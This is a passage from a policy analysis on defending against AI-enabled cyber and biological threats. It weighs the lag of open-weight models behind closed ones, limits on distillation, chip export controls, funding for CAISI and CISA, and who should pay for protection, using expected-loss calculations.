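Suppose a new closed model can break into hospital scanners, and hospitals need 12 months from its release to isolate the scanners from the rest of their networks. If an open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months after release, attackers have an unguarded tool for the last 5 to 8 months of that work. The Singapore Consensus gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months, which would make that period anywhere from zero to nine months.

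The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because some hospitals would finish and be safe before others. But it also assumes that all of them would start on the first day, which is optimistic.

The gap shrinks if defenders can start sooner. If tests of earlier models gave them six months' warning, the gap would be two months at most, and there would be no gap if the lag were six months or more. Toner recommends better forecasting of capabilities for this reason.

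Lengthening the lag helps some defenses much more than others. Three extra months would cut the hospitals' gap from 5–8 months to 2–5 months. A new vaccine factory that took three years to build would have a gap of 29–32 months, and three extra months would remove only about a tenth of it. A patch that customers can install within a month doesn't need the extra time.

For some attacks, the delay that guardrails provide is already over. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. New guardrails on American models can't prevent this, so browser makers have to deliver fixes faster.

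### Limits on distillation

A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers can skip much of the work needed to produce them. Stopping this copying might therefore lengthen the time other developers take to catch up.

There is good evidence that copying is common. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April that DeepSeek's early efforts probably used a few thousand samples. Anthropic later reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

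The evidence that copying determines the length of the lag is much weaker. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, points out that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind, a pattern he thinks independent research would be unlikely to produce. But published research or the falling cost of repeating earlier work could also produce it. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese developers.

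Distillation may also transfer the most dangerous skills poorly. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 of them on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. If so, stopping distillation would delay the worst attacks less than it would delay ordinary chatbots. This is only a hypothesis, and GLM-5.3 later succeeded on the same benchmark, which shows that Chinese open-weight models can acquire such skills by some means.

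Enforcement is difficult because each account can look normal. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy customer might also send. Developers also allow some kinds of distillation, so they can't block everyone who collects a model's answers. Comparing suspicious accounts across companies would help. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify foreign copiers and share what it knows with American developers. Trusted access also helps, since copiers can't train on answers they never receive.

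The House report recommends penalizing illicit copying, but also building an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. If American companies publish models nearly as capable as the best ones, they will themselves shorten the lag between frontier and open-weight models.

### Controls on chips

Export controls apply earlier, during training. A Chinese developer with fewer advanced chips should take longer to train a model that matches the best American models. Toner considers the controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit how many developers can build the largest computing clusters.

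In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued for stricter controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June. He cited estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of its Chinese rival Huawei, and that Huawei will produce only about 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of chips holds them back. They have little reason to invent this weakness, so their statements are good evidence that the controls have some effect.

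Yet the lag has not grown. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag still fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026. Supporters of the controls can fairly answer that the lag might have been even shorter without them, or that the government enforced them badly. Feith describes several ways around them:

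- **Smuggling.** Independent analysts estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- **Foreign subsidiaries.** A gap in the rules apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about a year, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on May 31, 2026.
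- **Rented computing power.** The cloud services that Chhabra wanted closed to Chinese companies were still open to them in June.

Bills before the Senate address some of these routes. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diverted chips, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to cloud services. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

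As a rough estimate of what better enforcement might gain, suppose that a Chinese developer has to quadruple its computing power every year to keep pace (an invented figure), and that it loses the third that came from smuggling. It would have to increase its remaining computing power by half to recover, which would take about three and a half months (log 1.5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.29 years). The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because chips already smuggled into China would stay there. The developer could also make up some of the loss through distillation, which is a reason to combine better enforcement with measures against distillation.

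Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without facing comparable controls, so it would seek self-sufficiency in chips anyway. His reply is persuasive about China's intentions, but controls could still make Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's weaker chips, and those sales would help fund better ones.

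Success is also hard to define. In an interview with Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. A policy meant to weaken China's military could succeed without lengthening the lag of open-weight models.

To close the hospitals' gap on its own, the lag would have to grow from 4–7 months to 12. The evidence on distillation and chips gives no reason to expect an effect that large. Starting to isolate the scanners earlier is more dependable, because each month of warning that hospitals use removes a month of exposure.

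## What protection would cost and who would pay

Isolating a hospital's scanners early costs money, as do the other protections. Congress gives CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, about $2.6 billion a year, mostly for defense against attacks of any kind. CAISI, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gets about $11 million. OpenAI and its foundation have promised much larger sums.

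### Budgets, proposals and promises

A federal agency can generally spend only what Congress appropriates. A congressional authorization permits a later appropriation but provides no money, and a president's budget request is only a proposal.

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, $1.85 billion. This included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The statement accompanying the law says "up to" $10 million, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports. NIST's own figure for CAISI is slightly higher, at $11.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which puts the president's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. Stopgap laws usually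 continue the previous year's funding, so CAISI probably still has about $11 million a year.

Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, $77 million more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. More than $60 million would pay for hiring. At least $5 million, less than 0.2 percent of the total, would pay for AI-enabled tests of civilian agencies' defenses.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, training and technical help for organizations such as water utilities and local governments. OpenAI separately lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security. It also says the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in medical research, jobs, community programs and AI resilience. Part of that counts toward the foundation's $25 billion pledge.

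The table also includes three sums from earlier sections or proposals discussed below.

| Sum | Year | Payer | Purpose | Status | Aimed at AI threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.0 million | Fiscal 2026 | US taxpayers | CAISI | Appropriated | Largely |
| At least $55 million, including money for CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | US taxpayers | NIST's AI research and measurement | Appropriated | Partly |
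| $28.0 million | Fiscal 2027 | US taxpayers | CAISI | Proposed by the president | Largely |
| $59.2 million a year | Proposed in 2025 | US taxpayers | A CAISI with 100 staff | Proposed by researchers | Largely |
| $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2029 | US taxpayers, developers and auditors | CAISI, including new oversight duties | Proposed in the June draft | Largely |
| About $2.6 billion | Fiscal 2026 | US taxpayers | CISA | Appropriated | General |
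| About $2.68 billion | Fiscal 2027 | US taxpayers | CISA | Proposed by Senate appropriators | General, with at least $5 million for AI-enabled testing |
| Nearly $500 million | 2025 | US taxpayers | 22 mRNA vaccine projects | Government began winding them down | General |
| $1 billion | September 2026 to about March 2027 | OpenAI | Cyber defense of essential services | Promised, largely as services | Largely |
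| $17 million | 2026 | OpenAI | Open-source security | Promised | Partly |
| At least $1 billion | Over one year | OpenAI Foundation | Medical research, jobs, communities and AI resilience | Promised | Partly |
| $25 billion | No end date given | OpenAI Foundation | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Promised | Partly |

Only part of the extra $17 million NIST wants for CAISI would pay for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. NIST also wants to use the money to speed up innovation and promote American AI abroad.

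The value of OpenAI's $1 billion is hard to judge because the company sells most of what it is giving away. It may be counting access at the normal price, even if providing that access costs much less. The offer could still be very useful to a utility that can't afford the models. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that such organizations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. OpenAI's training and technical help address part of that problem. The company wants recipients to use the whole sum within six months, but replacing old pumps and scanners will take much longer.

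### What $11 million buys

In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers estimated the cost of an adequate CAISI in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their budget covers 100 staff, including ten cyber experts and ten biologists. Salaries of $190,000 each, plus benefits and overhead, come to $34.2 million. Contracts, grants, events and travel add $20 million, and computing adds $5 million.

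That is about $592,000 per staff member. At the same rate, $11 million would support about 19 people, $28 million about 47, and $100 million about 169. These comparisons are rough because a smaller agency might spend less on contracts, and because the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would add to CAISI's work by requiring it to license private auditors, review their findings and receive incident reports.

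CAISI's earlier funding was also less secure than it looked. Egan and colleagues describe a $10 million award in 2024 from a federal technology fund. Agencies usually have to repay the fund's grants within five years. By November 2025, the fund had transferred almost 60 percent of the money, and NIST had already repaid 20 percent.

The computing is relatively cheap because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Khan thinks the harder problems are competing with industry for experts and building classified computer systems. The June draft would let CAISI pay staff up to the vice president's salary, which would help, but a leading AI company can offer more.

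A shortage of testers matters more when a law sets a deadline for their reviews. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. OpenAI's June blueprint would also allow release if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that the safeguard would be weakest when the agency was busiest. If an agency had the staff for six reviews a year and developers submitted ten models, four might reach the public without a completed review. Cutting the agency's budget would also weaken the law, because the agency could complete fewer reviews in time.

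### Illustration: a $1 trillion catastrophe

To compare measures, a planner must estimate how much harm each would prevent. Suppose an AI-enabled catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $1 billion a year. A measure that cuts the chance by 30 percent is worth $300 million a year, so it is a good investment if it costs less. If the chance is 1 percent, the same measure is worth $3 billion a year.

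Whether a measure is worth its cost can therefore depend on the probability. Suppose the CAISI that Egan and colleagues propose would cut the chance by 5 percent (an invented figure). If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, it would prevent $50 million in expected losses, less than its $59.2 million cost. At 1 percent, it would prevent $500 million, more than eight times its cost.

Experience won't soon settle the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 98 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and still 82 percent if it is 1 percent, so 20 quiet years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Trials of how much AI helps attackers can narrow the range, but they measure success at particular tasks, and a catastrophe also depends on who tries to cause one and how well defenders respond.

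A planner who can't choose between the estimates can average them. If both seem equally likely to be right, the average is 0.55 percent, and a 30 percent cut is worth $1.65 billion. Even a planner who gives the higher estimate only a 10 percent chance of being right should value the cut at $570 million, nearly twice its value under the lower estimate. But an alarming estimate can dominate the average even when few people believe it, which gives advocates a reason to exaggerate.

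It may be easier to ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. If the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses, a program that costs $100 million a year and cuts the chance by 30 percent breaks even at a yearly chance of about one in 3,000. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

The June draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would bring this dispute into audits. It defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Two competent auditors could disagree tenfold about the same model's risk. CAISI could reduce the disagreement by publishing a range of probabilities for all auditors to use.

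The calculation also overstates the benefit of adding a second measure, which can only reduce the risk that remains after the first. At the lower probability, a second 30 percent cut is worth $210 million rather than $300 million. But a society may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, just as a family pays more for home insurance than it expects to receive in claims.

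### Measures that pay off at a low probability

Some measures are worth having even if the catastrophe never comes, because they also reduce ordinary losses. Suppose two measures each cost $200 million a year. One works only against engineered weapons and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 30 percent. The other, perhaps better ventilation, cuts it by only 10 percent but also saves $220 million a year by reducing ordinary illness. The table shows the net gain or loss from each, again with invented figures.

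| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Weapons-only measure | Measure with everyday benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Loses $170 million | Gains $30 million |
| 0.1% | Gains $100 million | Gains $120 million |
| 1% | Gains $2.8 billion | Gains $1.02 billion |

The weapons-only measure is the better choice if the yearly chance exceeds about 0.11 percent. A skeptic and someone very worried about AI should therefore rank the two measures differently, but both have reason to fund the one with everyday benefits.

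Offline backups and sewage testing have such benefits too. The value of stockpiled smallpox drugs depends much more on the probability of a rare event. The same is true of classifiers that block requests related to biological weapons, although Anthropic's cost so little to run that even a small probability might justify them. A planner should also count the work that legitimate researchers lose when classifiers block their requests.

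### Two lists of priorities

Researchers and developers have published lists of what to fund, but the main ones don't compare how much harm each dollar would prevent. Egan and colleagues group nine recommendations under three aims: helping the government understand AI's dangers, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. Their first recommendation is to make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly. Later recommendations include contingency plans, joint exercises with companies and a permanent board to investigate AI incidents.

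Egan and colleagues' appendix gives costs only for CAISI. Several of their other proposals would probably be cheap. An exercise, for example, mainly takes people's time. The investigation board would need more resources than its predecessor for cyber incidents, which relied on part-time members and companies' voluntary cooperation and completed only three major investigations. Egan and colleagues want the new board to have full-time members with the power to demand evidence.

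In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI wants to first give CAISI permanent legal authority and enough money. Congress would require CAISI to evaluate models before release only after the agency had built up its expertise. OpenAI also wants the government to invest in biological defense, cybersecurity, infrastructure and rapid response, but it doesn't say how much. Among other things, it aims for defensive abilities to grow faster than offensive ones. Khan points out that nobody has defined how to measure this, so officials couldn't tell whether they had spent enough.

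OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month, adds five areas of work:

- access to advanced models for trusted defenders
- faster development of drugs, vaccines and other medical defenses
- early warning of outbreaks
- better diagnostics and preparation
- measurement of AI's risks and benefits

This plan puts access for defenders first, and the cyber plan that OpenAI published in April starts with "democratizing cyber defense." OpenAI sells the models that defenders would use, so its priorities also suit its business. That doesn't make them wrong, but a government should compare spending on access with other uses of the money, such as shared technicians for small utilities.

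Funding CAISI first makes sense if Congress plans to rely on its tests, because a testing law achieves little without people to run the tests. But neither list shows that CAISI should be funded before hospitals or vaccine factories when money is short.

### Who should pay

The argument for having taxpayers pay is that protection benefits everyone, including people who never use AI, and no company could charge them all. Under OpenAI's biodefense plan, the company would supply models and expertise while governments funded testing facilities and supported manufacturing capacity. Public funding is reasonable for factories, but the plan would leave taxpayers paying for many of the most expensive parts.

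Public money is also unreliable. The president's request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million but cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST also writes the standards for DNA synthesis screening, so biological defense could weaken even as funding for AI testing grows.

Developers have a stronger obligation to pay for testing, because they profit from the products that make it necessary. They would also benefit if testing prevented a disaster. Egan and colleagues warn that a serious AI incident could set the industry back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Under the June draft, CAISI could recover its costs by charging fees to large developers and licensed auditors. These fees would create less of a conflict of interest than payments to private auditors, because a developer couldn't replace CAISI.

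If CAISI divided the fees equally, it would favor the largest companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If five companies split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.2 percent for one earning $10 billion. Fees in proportion to revenue would avoid this disparity, but a foreign developer that publishes its weights and does no business in the United States would still pay nothing.

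Liability would make developers pay after harm occurs, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to prevent it. OpenAI says in its blueprint that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and give companies no blanket protection. Khan replies that this leaves the legal standard undecided, including whether following the rules would protect a company in court. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a developer that can't pay for all the damage has too little financial reason to prevent it. If a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in damage has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $50 billion in assets has an expected loss of at most $50 million.

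Infrastructure owners know their equipment best, and some have put off repairs to save money. If taxpayers covered every upgrade, careful owners would subsidize careless ones. But what owners can afford depends heavily on their size. A $200,000 controller costs 40 cents per customer for a utility with 500,000 customers and $100 for one with 2,000. Large utilities can reasonably recover the cost through their rates, while small ones need grants or shared staff.

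Insurers could spread the cost and charge less to organizations that install patches and keep offline backups. Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all the hospitals share one flaw that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of exploiting, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion if the attack succeeds. It may then exclude such attacks or need a government guarantee, which would leave taxpayers to cover the largest losses. The government could require insured hospitals to isolate their old equipment in exchange for the guarantee.
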